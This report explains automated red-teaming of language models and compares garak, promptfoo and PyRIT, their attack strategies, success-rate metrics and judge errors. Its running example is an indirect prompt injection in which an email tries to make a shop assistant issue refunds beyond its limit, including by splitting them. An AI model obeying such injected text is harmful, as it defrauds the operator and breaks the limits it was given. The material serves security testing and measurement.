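# Script-driven and agent-driven automated red-teaming tools: what each finds and how repeatable the findings are

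## How automated red-teaming works, and where scripts end and agents begin

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it to find its flaws before someone hostile does. The term comes from warfare and reached AI through computer security. Attacks on language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, usually consist of text that might make the model leak data, produce forbidden content or take an action it shouldn't. People can red-team by hand, but it is slow, and the results depend a good deal on who is doing it. Automated red-teaming tools use software to carry out the attacks. Well-known open-source ones include garak, PyRIT and promptfoo.

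Some of these tools send attack texts from a fixed library. Others use a second language model as the attacker, which reads the replies and decides what to try next. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had one language model write test attacks against another, according to *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026). Packaged tools, usually called scanners, followed over the next two years. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) described one of them, and that autumn *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four.

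### The loop

The tools have much the same design. An attacker component produces an input, the system under test (the target) responds, a judge decides whether the attack succeeded, and the tool records the outcome in a report. Brokman and colleagues found this design in all four scanners they examined. Each scanner's test suite pairs every attacker with an evaluator that checks for the failure that attacker is meant to cause.

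Suppose a shop runs a support assistant built on a language model. Every morning an employee asks it to work through the inbox. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and replies, and it can refund up to $50 without a manager's approval. A tester wants to know whether an email can make it refund $500 without that approval.

The attacker component supplies the payload, which is the text of an email, and the tool delivers it to the inbox. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never talks to the assistant but hides instructions in content that it reads while working, and the assistant follows them. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines this more formally. The model receives a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the operator's standing instructions, u is the user's request and d is the data that the model reads while carrying out the request. The model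 should obey s and u but not follow any instructions in d. An indirect injection plants a text x in d so that the model treats x as an instruction and violates the intent of s or u. In the shop, s contains the $50 rule, u is the employee's request to clear the inbox, and d is the emails.

The assistant might refuse or issue a refund, and a judge determines which it did. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes the response and the original harmful request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A crude judge might search the assistant's answer for the words "refund issued", but it would also count a response that promises money without sending any. A program could instead check the shop's ledger for a refund above $50 without a manager's approval. A second language model could judge the whole exchange,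 which is useful when the harm has no recognizable pattern. All of these judges make mistakes, and some make many.

Finally, the tool reports what it sent, what came back and what the judge decided. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, describes much the same procedure and includes a case similar to the shop example. A support ticket contains instructions in white text on a white background, and the paired check tests whether the assistant fetches a database password and then uses any tool that sends data outside. OWASP also advises testers to use the same interface as real traffic, so that the test includes any filters in front of the model.

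### Five degrees of adaptivity

Tools differ mostly in the attacker component, and in how far anything the target does can change what it sends.

The least adaptive tools can't change their attacks in response to the target's replies. Such a tool has a library of, say, 200 emails that somebody wrote long before this shop existed, each with a slot for the tester's goal. One is written to look like a note from head office, another like an error message. The tool sends all 200 in order, and the reply to number 12 has no effect on number 13. Damianakis and Psounis use a ready-made injection of this sort from AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tests, as the baseline for measuring adaptive attackers.

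The next step up is to change every payload mechanically before sending it. Base64, a common encoding, turns "refund" into "cmVmdW5k"; other changes translate the email, swap in synonyms or alter the formatting. garak's term for such changes is "buffs", and Derczynski and colleagues list lowercasing, paraphrase, encoding and back-translation (into another language and back again) among them. With five changes, the shop's 200 emails become 1,200, counting the originals, but the gain is less than sixfold because the request is the same in all six versions. The changes mainly affect whether a filter, or the model through its own training, recognises the request as an attack. OWASP accordingly treats variation as a test of the detection mechanisms.

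A language model can also write the payloads before the run begins. The tester tells it that the shop sells kitchenware, has a $50 limit, and gets many complaints about late parcels. The model then writes 300 emails that fit this description, placing the injected instruction inside, for example, a believable story about a broken kettle. These emails will often suit the target better than anything in a general library. But once written, they are as fixed as those in the library, and the tool sends them in the same way.

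An attacker model that sees the target's replies can adapt its next attempt to them. Suppose the assistant answers the kettle email by explaining that refunds above $50 need a manager's approval. The attacker model can then write a new email claiming that a manager has already agreed. If that fails, it uses the new reply to try again. According to *MobileProbe* (2026), PAIR and TAP established this pattern, with one language model as attacker, one as target and one as judge. PAIR refines a prompt step by step, while TAP builds a tree of alternative prompts and drops the branches that seem unlikely to work.

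The judge's output also steers the search here. In AutoPI, the tool that Damianakis and Psounis built, the test environment's own checker decides whether an attack succeeded, and a language model separately diagnoses the failures. The model picks from a fixed set of failure modes (for instance, the target treated the text as data and ignored it, or flagged it as out of place) and adds one factual sentence. Its instructions rule out proposing a remedy, which is left to the attacker model. Separating the verdict from the diagnosis is sensible, because when one judge does both, a wrong verdict puts an error in the report and can also stop the search early or misdirect it.

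At the highest degree, the attacker is a full agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system with a language model at its core that plans, calls tools, acts, observes the result, adapts and maintains state. Such an attacker can investigate the shop as well as send it messages. It might notice that the assistant looks up the order before each refund but never the customer's earlier refunds, and hypothesize that the refund limit applies to each transaction but not to the total. It then uses a tool to place four small test orders, requests $45 back on each, and receives $180 in total. It records in its memory that splitting refunds works, for use on the next target.

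*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with this kind of memory, though it attacks chat models, not shops. A planner ranks a library of attack methods by how well each has worked so far on the type of harm being tested, and tries them in that order. When it runs out of methods or budget, it groups the failures, diagnoses what they have in common, and refines a method, combines several or invents one. The new method stays in the library only if it succeeds where earlier attempts failed.

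The $180 example also shows that a tool can report only what its judge can recognise, however inventive the attacker is. A judge that looks for any refund above $50 would record four failed attempts, and the tool's report would omit the flaw the agent found.

### Where the line falls

In the rest of this report, a tool is agent-driven if the target's behaviour influences what the tool sends next, and script-driven otherwise. Script-driven tools send fixed payloads, mechanical variants of them, or payloads that a model wrote in advance. Agent-driven tools revise their payloads after each reply or carry out a planned investigation. This definition of "agent" is looser than Shahriar and colleagues', because it includes an attacker model that only rewrites an email after a refusal and may have no tools and very little memory.

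Brokman and colleagues draw the line differently, by when the attacks are written. Their static attacks may come from a language model, provided it wrote them beforehand, while their "LLM-based" attacks come from a model that writes during the run. This usually gives the same classification as feedback, that is, whether the tool uses the replies it gets. The two criteria disagree about a tool whose model composes new emails during the run but never reads a reply. Like a script, such a tool cannot follow up a near miss, but a second run will send different emails unless somebody saved the first batch. Feedback seems the better criterion for a comparison that is partly about discovery, but for tools like this one it also matters whether the texts were saved.

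Scripts and agents are ways of working, and a single tool, such as garak, can use both. Most of garak's probes, each of which sends one family of attacks, follow a set plan. Derczynski and colleagues say that a set plan can make an audit brittle and limits how much of the input space it reaches, so they added probes in which a red-teaming model converses with the target. Readers therefore need to know which probes ran to interpret a report that garak found nothing.

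### Counting successes

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), but the name covers more than one quantity. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) says that ASR typically means the share of attempts that breach the model's safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that published figures instead tend to be the share of attack goals achieved, with a varying number of tries allowed for each goal. The first of these quantities is ASR per attempt. ASR@k is the share of scenarios, each pairing one task with one attack goal, that the attacker breaks at least once within k attempts. Technique coverage is the share of a fixed list of attack techniques for which at least one attack succeeded.

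Here are invented results for two tools. Each tool worked from a list of ten techniques and made ten attempts on each of twenty scenarios in the shop.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, of 200 | 60 | 24 |
| ASR per attempt | 30% | 12% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, of 20 | 16 | 11 |
| ASR@10 | 80% | 55% |
| Techniques with a success, of 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Technique coverage | 20% | 70% |

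Tool A has the higher figure for both success rates, but it has found only two techniques that work and uses them everywhere. A shop that fixed those two weaknesses would stop all of Tool A's attacks but remain open to at least five other techniques that Tool B would have revealed. Judging from the table, either tool could be the script or the agent. An adaptive attacker that goes for the quickest success tends to settle on a few techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a real case from another system, ASPIRE. A search that only exploited what already worked had a higher ASR than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the exploring search found 81.

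ASR@k is easy to misread because it rises with k even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier tries. A language model's output is partly random, so the same email may fail on one try and succeed on the next. If a payload succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 2% and k = 50, that is 64%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model, but the first was allowed 392 responses per request and the second only one. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

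One cannot convert an average ASR per attempt into ASR@k without knowing how the successes are spread across scenarios. With an average of 10%, ASR@10 is about 65% if attempts succeed 10% of the time in each of the twenty scenarios, but only 10% if they always succeed in two scenarios and never in the other eighteen.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, now an old model, 50 times each with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. In an earlier study, which used a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model. Repetition alone therefore did nearly as well as the best of those methods. An agent that breaks a target within 50 attempts is weak evidence for the agent's value unless we also know how well sending a fixed payload 50 times would have worked.

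Coverage is also worth reporting because a test that leaves out some techniques can make a target look more robust than it is, but never less. A target is only as robust as its resistance to the technique that works best against it, and the test may have left that technique out. The effect can be large. In an example from Damianakis and Psounis, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one particular technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not use it enough.

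One weakness of technique coverage is that it depends on the list of techniques. AutoPI's list has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and a coarser or finer list would give different percentages. Another is that it counts only techniques that succeeded, so a low figure may mean that the tool tried few of the techniques or that the target resisted most of them. Telling these apart requires a record of what the tool sent.

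### Three questions

"Which tool is better?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Coverage can mean how much of an existing list of known attacks a tool tests. The tester wants to know which of those attacks work on the target and which nobody tried. OWASP asks testers to set minimum coverage before they start and to report untested categories explicitly, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings".

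Another question is whether a tool finds anything unknown. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that measures something from red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof". A percentage is of little use for the second purpose, because one confirmed case of the $45 refunds is enough, whatever share of attempts succeeded. It is harder to decide how new a finding must be to count as unknown, since it could be anything from a new wording of an old trick to a new kind of flaw.

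A tester can check whether a result is repeatable by replaying it, which means sending the saved payload again unchanged. Suppose an email gets $500 out of the assistant on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the tester replays it twenty times and it works seven times. The finding is still valid, with a success rate of 35%. OWASP wants the report to include that rate and the steps to reproduce the finding. Repeating the whole test with a script-driven tool means sending the same library again. With an agent-driven tool, it could mean either replaying the email that worked or restarting the search, which may find a different email or none.

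## What the documentation of garak, promptfoo and PyRIT shows

A tool's documentation shows what the tool can send and what information its judge receives. For the refund assistant, that is enough to rule out many possible findings, though not to predict how many flaws the tool will find. Suppose a tester runs garak, promptfoo and PyRIT in turn against a copy of the shop with invented customers and orders.

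### garak

garak comes closest of the three to a conventional security scanner. It is open source, and NVIDIA and an outside community both update it, as Derczynski and colleagues explain on the project's site. The current version is 0.17.1 according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison last updated on 9 November. The package page of garak for version 0.15.0, a little older, describes an ordinary run.

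The run starts with a "generator", garak's confusing name for the connection to the target. The term refers to generating replies, not attacks. garak has ready-made generators for the large model providers and a general one for any web interface that returns plain text or JSON. None of them delivers email, so the tester writes a short piece of code that takes a text from garak, puts it in the shop's inbox, asks the assistant to clear the inbox and returns the answer to garak.

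Probes supply the texts. One family contains well-known role-play jailbreaks, another hides requests in encodings, and a third inserts invisible or look-alike characters. Garak's release notes also mention what garak calls latent injection, instructions planted inside a longer document. This is the closest match in the library to the shop's hostile email. Buffs can then change the texts before garak sends them. The buffs in the release notes include Base64 and character codes.

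garak sends each text ten times by default. A detector, which is garak's name for a judge, scores the replies, and each probe comes with its own recommended detector. If any reply counts as a failure, the report marks that row FAIL and gives the failure rate, which is an ASR per attempt. Since version 0.14.1 garak has also calculated confidence intervals for these rates, according to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools.

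A tester can send the same email to a bare chat model ten times without the earlier emails affecting the later replies. With the shop's assistant, if the first email obtains a refund, the order records will have changed before the second arrives, unless the tester's connecting code resets the shop each time.

The larger problem is that the library probes are written for preset goals. Those on the package page target toxic language, malware, false claims, memorised training data and similar failures. They may well reveal that the assistant obeys hidden instructions in general, but none of them contains a request for $500, and no detector on the list would recognise an unauthorised refund. A tester can write a new probe and detector for this, but garak then only repeats an attack the tester supplied.

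garak keeps three logs: a debugging log, a full report of the run and a "hit log" of the attempts that succeeded. The full report has an entry for each attempt when the replies arrive and another after scoring. A tester can therefore see which techniques garak tried without success and which it never tried, and can take texts for replay from the hit log.

### garak's adaptive probes

Besides a payload library and good record-keeping, garak has probes in which an attacker model reads the target's replies. Three of these, atkgen, GOAT and agent_breaker, differ considerably from one another.

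The package page describes atkgen as a prototype and "mostly stateless", meaning it carries little over from one exchange to the next. Its attacker is GPT-2, a small, old model that the developers trained further on attacks that had drawn toxic replies. It can only try to draw toxic replies. In the shop, it might show whether a customer can goad the assistant into insults.

The GOAT probe is more capable. It implements a method from *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, which gives a general-purpose model seven attack techniques, such as changing the target's persona or presenting the request as a hypothetical, and prompts it to reason about which to use. According to garak's reference page, on each turn the attacker model writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about how that reply relates to the goal, a strategy, and finally the message, which is the only part the target receives.

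By default, the probe draws five goals at random from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and allows five turns for each. None of those goals relate to kitchenware, so the tester has to replace them with a custom one, such as obtaining a refund above $50 without a manager's approval. If the assistant keeps mentioning the manager, the attacker model's next message might be a hypothetical question about what an approval would look like.

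A GOAT run uses one judge to decide when to stop and a separate detector to score the outcome. When the tester runs several copies of a conversation in parallel, a setting determines which replies the detector scores. By default, the attack on a goal ends as soon as one copy succeeds, and the detector scores every reply from that turn. Under the alternative setting, the probe waits until all the copies have finished and passes on only the last turn, so the detector never receives a success that one copy reached at turn two. Two GOAT scores may therefore differ because of this setting rather than any difference between the targets. garak's developers recommend different models for attacker, target and judge, because using one model in several roles can produce false negatives.

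The probe best suited to the shop is agent_breaker, which attacks agents through their tools. The tester can list the agent's tools in a file. If the list is empty, the probe queries the agent for its tools, according to garak's documentation. The attacker model analyses each tool for possible weaknesses and writes an attack to match. For the refund tool, the attack might claim an approval to get round the limit. If an attack fails, the model uses all the earlier attempts to write an improved one. By default, the probe makes up to five attempts per tool, and it stops at the first success.

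This is much closer to an investigation than anything in the library, but it has two limitations. Each attempt opens a new conversation, so the attacker can learn from failures but can't use several messages to make the assistant more compliant. The same attacker model also verifies success by reading the conversation, so it might count an attack as successful when the assistant merely claims to have sent $500.

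A plain garak run probably includes neither GOAT nor agent_breaker. According to the package page, garak runs all its probes by default, but the reference pages mark both of these "active = False", the setting for probes that run only when the tester asks for them. A tester who uses the default settings therefore gets something very close to a script, and may never learn that the package also contains an agent. Garak also assigns each probe a tier based on how seriously to take a bad result, with tier 1 the most serious. GOAT is in tier 1 and agent_breaker is in tier 3.

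### promptfoo

promptfoo began as an independent product. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, which it joined in March 2026 according to a dated notice from Promptfoo, and the tool remains open source under the MIT licence. Agent Security Index gives its version as 0.125.1, from 25 October. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, recommends it for open-source red-teaming.

A tester starts by describing the application. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* calls this description the "purpose". Its example, for a healthcare assistant, covers the assistant's features, its users, and the data it can and can't reach. For the shop, the tester would write that the assistant answers customers' emails, can look up orders, and may refund up to $50, or more with a manager's approval. Plugins then produce attacks on particular weaknesses, and strategies determine how to deliver them. NVISO's *An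 introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), an outside account, describes the usual loop, in which the judge, called the grader, is also a language model.

The purpose guides both the attacks and the grading, so a careless description weakens both. If the tester leaves out the $50 limit, nothing directs the attacker model to target it or the grader to flag a response that breaks it. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* lists "Context is king" as its first takeaway.

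Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, including one for online shops that covers order fraud and abuse of refund policies. The tester can also state a rule and have a model write attacks on it. One of Promptfoo's example rules forbids late refunds without a manager-approved exception code. In a longer worked example, the grader fails any reply that "grants, promises, or simulates" an unauthorised exception. This criterion is sensible for a shop that may have to honour what its assistant promises, but it means that a failed test doesn't show whether any money was transferred.

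Eleven of Promptfoo's plugins take their attack texts from stored research datasets, such as BeaverTails and HarmBench. Most of the others have a model write new texts for the application the user describes. Even the stored texts can vary between runs, because the BeaverTails plugin picks its prompts at random, according to Promptfoo, and uses only five by default. The default for model-written attacks is also five per plugin.

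A preset is a named selection of plugins that follows a published framework. The OWASP preset follows OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. It fixes the categories but mostly not the texts, so two companies could both run it and have no attack in common. Each would have tried perhaps five attacks on a given weakness before the strategies multiplied them. A claim such as "we ran the OWASP preset" is therefore adequate evidence that somebody looked at each category, but weak evidence that a category is safe.

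promptfoo's usual command writes new attacks and then sends them, but a tester can run the two steps as separate commands to save the attacks and reuse them. A plugin also accepts the tester's own prompts, including sequences of several messages in a set order.

### promptfoo's strategies

Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* divides most delivery methods into static, dynamic and multi-turn. The static methods are encodings and templates, and Promptfoo acknowledges that they are easy to detect and that model developers have often patched against them. Another strategy, retry, adds tests that the target failed earlier to the new run, as a simple form of regression testing.

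Promptfoo runs three strategies by default. "Basic" sends the plugin's text unchanged, and "composite" chains several published jailbreak techniques. The meta-agent builds its own classification of attacks during the run and records which types have worked on the target. Promptfoo's *Meta-Agent Jailbreaks Strategy* recommends the meta-agent where a defence might block the obvious approaches and miss others, and a simpler method that rewrites and retries prompts where cost matters more.

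All three defaults send single messages. To test conversations, the tester has to add a strategy such as Hydra, which runs for ten turns by default and can go back and try another branch when the target refuses. Hydra can use what it learns in one conversation in all the others in the same scan. In the shop, it might find while testing for data leaks that the assistant defers to anyone who claims to be a supplier, and then use this when testing refunds. Hydra needs Promptfoo's own cloud service to coordinate the attacker, according to Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy*. Many plugins also rely on the company's servers to write their attacks, so the tester's copy doesn't contain the whole tool.

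Promptfoo's labels don't quite match the distinction between scripts and agents. For example, it classes Best-of-N as dynamic, but that strategy sends many variations of a prompt in parallel. No variation depends on the reply to another, so Best-of-N is a script when judged by whether it uses feedback.

Promptfoo reports that the meta-agent and Hydra raise success rates by 70–90%, compared with 20–30% for most of the encodings. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, given as round ranges without named targets. Promptfoo's published comparisons with rival tools are also vendor claims. The meta-agent and Hydra plausibly do raise success rates more than most of the encodings, but the size of the gap needs independent measurement.

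The defaults also call for care because one setting chooses both the model that writes the attacks and the model that grades them, and its documented default is OpenAI's GPT-5. If the shop's assistant also runs on GPT-5, the same model writes the attacks, answers them and grades the results, which garak's developers advise against. Changing the default takes a line or two of configuration.

### PyRIT

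Microsoft's package page, *PyRIT*, credits the tool to the Microsoft AI Red Team and outside contributors. It lists version 1.2.1, which is newer than the 1.1.0 in the November index. In April 2025 Microsoft also built PyRIT into its Azure AI Foundry platform under the name AI Red Teaming Agent, according to its *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025).

The package now includes a command-line scanner and a graphical interface, but PyRIT is at heart a framework, a set of parts that a tester assembles in Python. The fullest outside description is Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), which an industry body for cloud security produced jointly with a project of OWASP. The parts are:

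- targets, which connect PyRIT to the system under test;
- datasets of prompts or goals;
- converters, which change a prompt mechanically or translate it;
- attack strategies, which the Cloud Security Alliance calls orchestrators;
- scorers, which judge the replies;
- memory, a database of everything sent and received.

"Memory" here means a record for the tester, whereas Hydra's memory feeds into the next attack.

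The simplest way to use PyRIT is as a script. The tester loads a list of 200 emails, adds a converter or two, and has PyRIT send them all. PyRIT can also run conversations, where it helps to separate the goal from the text. Microsoft's *Releases* explains that version 0.10.0 stopped using one data type for both. An "objective" is what the tester wants to happen, such as a $500 refund without approval, and a "prompt" is one wording that might bring it about.

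For an adaptive attack, the tester supplies the objective and picks an attacker model. PyRIT then repeats the cycle of attack, reply and revision until a scorer judges that the attack has succeeded or the turns run out. The built-in strategies include TAP's tree search and Crescendo, which escalates gradually. Crescendo might open with an innocent question about the returns policy, move on to exceptions, and ask for the money at the end.

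Crescendo involves a fair amount of planning within one conversation, since it has to work towards a request that it hasn't yet made. There is very little planning outside the conversation, because a person chooses the objective, the strategy, the attacker model and the scorer. PyRIT won't test whether the shop checks earlier refunds unless somebody has already made that the objective. SecurityWeek described the same division when the tool first came out, with the user controlling the strategy and PyRIT changing its tactics in response to the target.

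The choice of attacker model matters because, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes, many well-known models refuse to write attacks and those that agree vary in quality. An expert therefore has to spend time finding a suitable one. Two teams that report using PyRIT's Crescendo attack may have used attacker models of very different quality.

### The components on the scale of adaptivity

Only the parts that produce or deliver attacks have a place on the five-degree scale. Connections, judges and logs serve scripts and agents alike.

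| Degree | garak | promptfoo | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed texts | Most probes | Dataset plugins, the tester's own prompts, jailbreak templates, retry | Static datasets |
| Mechanical changes | Buffs, encoding probes | Base64 and other encodings, Best-of-N | Converters |
| Texts a model writes before the run | None among the probes above | Most plugins, custom policies | Datasets that a model generates |
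| Revision after each reply | atkgen and GOAT, among others | Simple jailbreak, tree-based, Crescendo, GOAT | Red-teaming, Crescendo and tree-of-attacks strategies |
| Planned investigation | agent_breaker, in part | Meta-agent and Hydra, in part | None built in |

The bottom row is marked "in part" because none of these attackers does everything that the agent in the shop example did. agent_breaker analyzes the target's tools but has none of its own. Hydra and the meta-agent learn across a scan, but they too act only by sending messages. A tester who wants an attacker that places four test orders and then claims on each would have to build it.

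Each tool covers at least four of the five degrees, so a comparison that gives only the tools' names omits the most important fact about the runs, which is the degrees they used. The tools differ in their defaults. garak uses its library, promptfoo uses texts that a model writes for the application plus some single-message adaptation, and PyRIT uses whatever the tester assembles.

### What a default run cannot reach

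The Cloud Security Alliance examined whether PyRIT can test agents. Its main finding is that PyRIT evaluates the target's written output without observing its actions. PyRIT has no built-in model of an agent's state, permissions or tool calls.

If a hostile email leads the assistant to issue a $500 refund but reply that it has passed the request to a manager, a scorer that looks for refusals would record a successful defence. If the assistant instead announces a refund that the payment system then blocks, the scorer would record a breach. Tests of permissions have the same weakness. PyRIT can test whether the assistant acts on a prompt that says it now has a manager's powers. Whether the refund system would let it use those powers is a separate and arguably more important question.

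Long workflows are also hard to test. PyRIT can keep up a conversation over many turns, but the Cloud Security Alliance found no built-in way to detect drift in an agent's behaviour over time, and no support for targets made of several cooperating agents. The evaluation dates from June 2026, and PyRIT has had new releases since.

The numbers in this evaluation are less trustworthy than its account of the architecture. It rates PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for core red-teaming, 80% for testing agents through prompts and 40% for validating whole systems, without explaining how it got these figures. An appendix reports 20 memory-poisoning prompts with 18 refusals, one success and one ambiguous reply. But it instructs the scorer to answer only "yes" or "no", which rules out an ambiguous result, and it lists the numbers under "expected output". The evaluation also recommends running the tests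 as the next step. The figures look like an example of what a report might contain, and are unsuitable to cite as a measurement of PyRIT or of any model.

The other two tools have similar gaps. garak's detectors score the target's output, and agent_breaker confirms success through conversation, so neither checks the shop's ledger. promptfoo goes somewhat further, as some of its plugins for coding agents target actions, such as changing files outside the permitted folder. Its "contexts" also let a tester run the same tests as an ordinary customer and as an administrator, each with its own saved session. However, no contexts are set up by default, and the default strategies send single messages, so they can't reach a flaw that takes three steps.

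Testers can close much of this gap with their own code. promptfoo accepts a script as the target, and the script can make any number of requests before it returns an output for grading. It could deliver the email, wait for the assistant to finish, check the ledger and add the amount refunded to the output. A custom generator in garak or a custom target in PyRIT could do the same. The judge could then catch a $500 refund whatever the assistant says. It would still pass four refunds of $45 unless the tester's code added them up.

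## Scanners compared on hand-labelled results

Measuring how often a tool's attacks work and how often its judge is right requires running the tool and having people read the replies. Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu did this for four open-source scanners in October 2024. The attack success rates they measured are now mainly of historical interest, but later audits have confirmed much of what they found about judges.

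### The Fujitsu comparison

The team started with 15 candidates, including promptfoo, and kept garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval. Giskard, made by a company of the same name, uses some fixed attacks, and for the rest a model writes prompts to suit a description of the target. CyberSecEval, made by Meta, uses only fixed tests, most of which check whether a model writes insecure code.

Each scanner used about 5,000 prompts in total to attack four models that have since been superseded: Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. Each scanner's own judge decided which attacks had succeeded. The researchers then labelled 1,045 attacks and responses by hand to see how often the judges were wrong. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest figure among the four models.

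| Tool and type of attack | Prompts | Success rate | Judge error, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak, context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak, code generation | 252 | 46–82% | 14.5–18.3% |
| garak, gradient-based | 41 | 36–51% | 0.05–0.2% |
| PyRIT, single-turn jailbreaks | 310 | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT, multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7% |
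| Giskard, jailbreaks | 90 | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard, context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 0.2–15.6% |
| CyberSecEval, code generation | 757 | 10–20% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreaks | 251 | 45–51% | 10.7–14.3% |

Context and continuation attacks use leading questions or unfinished text to get a model to produce biased or harmful content. Gradient-based attacks add a string of characters that a computer search has found to weaken a model's refusals.

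The last column, labelled "margin of error", measures the judge's mistakes, not sampling error. The highest value is 26.4%, for garak's context and continuation attacks on Command R. Brokman and colleagues equate this with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. At that rate, a judge would miss more than a third of the real successes.

Nine of the 40 error entries behind these ranges are below 1%, which is hard to believe. The appendix lists 60 hand-labelled prompts for garak's gradient-based attacks and 45 conversations for PyRIT's multi-turn ones. One mistake in 60 is already 1.7%, so an error of 0.05% isn't possible if the entries are shares of labelled replies. Most likely, somebody printed fractions with a percent sign, and 0.12% should be 12%, but the appendix neither confirms nor rules this out.

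It affects the study's conclusion that PyRIT has the most reliable judges. A simple average of the printed entries gives 8.1% for PyRIT and 8.8% for Giskard. If the nine small entries are fractions rather than percentages, the averages become 12.3% and 11.2%, which would make Giskard's judges more reliable than PyRIT's.

### Why the success rates don't rank scripts against agents

Brokman and colleagues saw a clear advantage in attack effectiveness for scanners that rely on fixed attacks. garak's jailbreaks succeeded more often than PyRIT's on all four models, but these results don't show that scripts are better than agents.

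Very little of the data concerns agents. A language model wrote PyRIT's single-turn prompts, but apparently no reply affected the next prompt, so by the criterion of feedback they were scripts too. That leaves the 20 multi-turn prompts. They succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-4o, which would be nine of 20 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 66%. garak's 55% on the same model is well inside that interval. The other three multi-turn rates (31%, 9% and 19%) can't be shares of 20 conversations, since those would be multiples of 5%. Perhaps the researchers ran some conversations more than once.

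The tools also tested for different things. CyberSecEval's code tests mostly check whether a model repeats an unsafe programming habit, while garak's code category includes requests for malware. Both tools used fixed prompts here, but garak's success rate was three to seven times CyberSecEval's on every model. Since two scripted tools can differ that much in the same category, a difference between garak and PyRIT may not be due to adaptivity.

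The scanners also differ in what they count as a success. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, its detector for one famous role-play jailbreak looks for a tag that the model prints when it adopts the role. One of PyRIT's multi-turn examples asks for a working program that records keystrokes, which is presumably much harder to obtain than a tag.

Comparing PyRIT's multi-turn attacks with its single-turn ones is fairer, although their goals may not match either. The multi-turn attacks did better on Command R (31% against 8%) and GPT-4o (45% against 9%), slightly better on Llama 3, and worse on Mistral Small. If anything, these results suggest that feedback helps. But PyRIT had been public for only a few months at the time, and the attacker models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

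Finally, each tool judged its own results, so its success rate depends partly on how strict its judge was. The single error figure for each entry doesn't show whether the judge counted too many successes or too few. Controlled experiments can avoid differences between judges by using the same program to judge every attacker.

### How judges go wrong

One of garak's text-matching judges has a list of refusal phrases and counts any reply that contains none of them as a successful attack. According to garak, the phrases come from ChatGPT refusals in an old collection of shared conversations. Suppose the shop's assistant answers the hostile email with "That one's for Dana to decide, so I've put it in her tray." No money has moved, but if the reply contains no phrase on the list, the judge reports a breach. The judge can also miss a real breach. If "I'm sorry" is on the list, then "I'm sorry about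 the kettle, I've refunded $500" counts as a refusal. Brokman and colleagues also found wrong verdicts caused by small changes in punctuation.

Model-based judges handle unfamiliar wording better, but the subject of a reply can mislead them. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, compared a model judge with human labels on 500 replies. The judge missed three unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then gave related but harmless information, such as why the request was dangerous or how to guard against the danger.

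Other judges mostly err by missing successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a check of 600 jailbreak attempts in which three automated evaluators together missed 23.6% of the true successes and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures. The miss rate ranged from 11.4% for cyber attacks to 33% for biology. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of testing tools, cites a bug report that PyRIT's scorers treated replies that were blocked, hedged or impossible to score as failed attacks. A tester who sees "0 successes" would therefore want to know how many attempts the scorer actually judged.

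When the target is an agent, a judge can read the record of what the agent did as well as its final answer. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports an audit of two such judges, which had to find the attack's intended effect in the record before counting it as a success. They agreed with manual inspection in 94% and 98% of the sampled cases, and every error was a failed attack counted as a success. These are good results, but they come from attacks with observable success criteria, which not every harm has.

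### Correcting a success rate

If people have labelled a sample of the replies, a tester can correct for the judge's mistakes. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity (the share of truly successful attacks it counts as successes) and specificity (the share of truly failed attacks it counts as failures).

The observed success rate mixes real successes that the judge caught with failures that it wrongly flagged:

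observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

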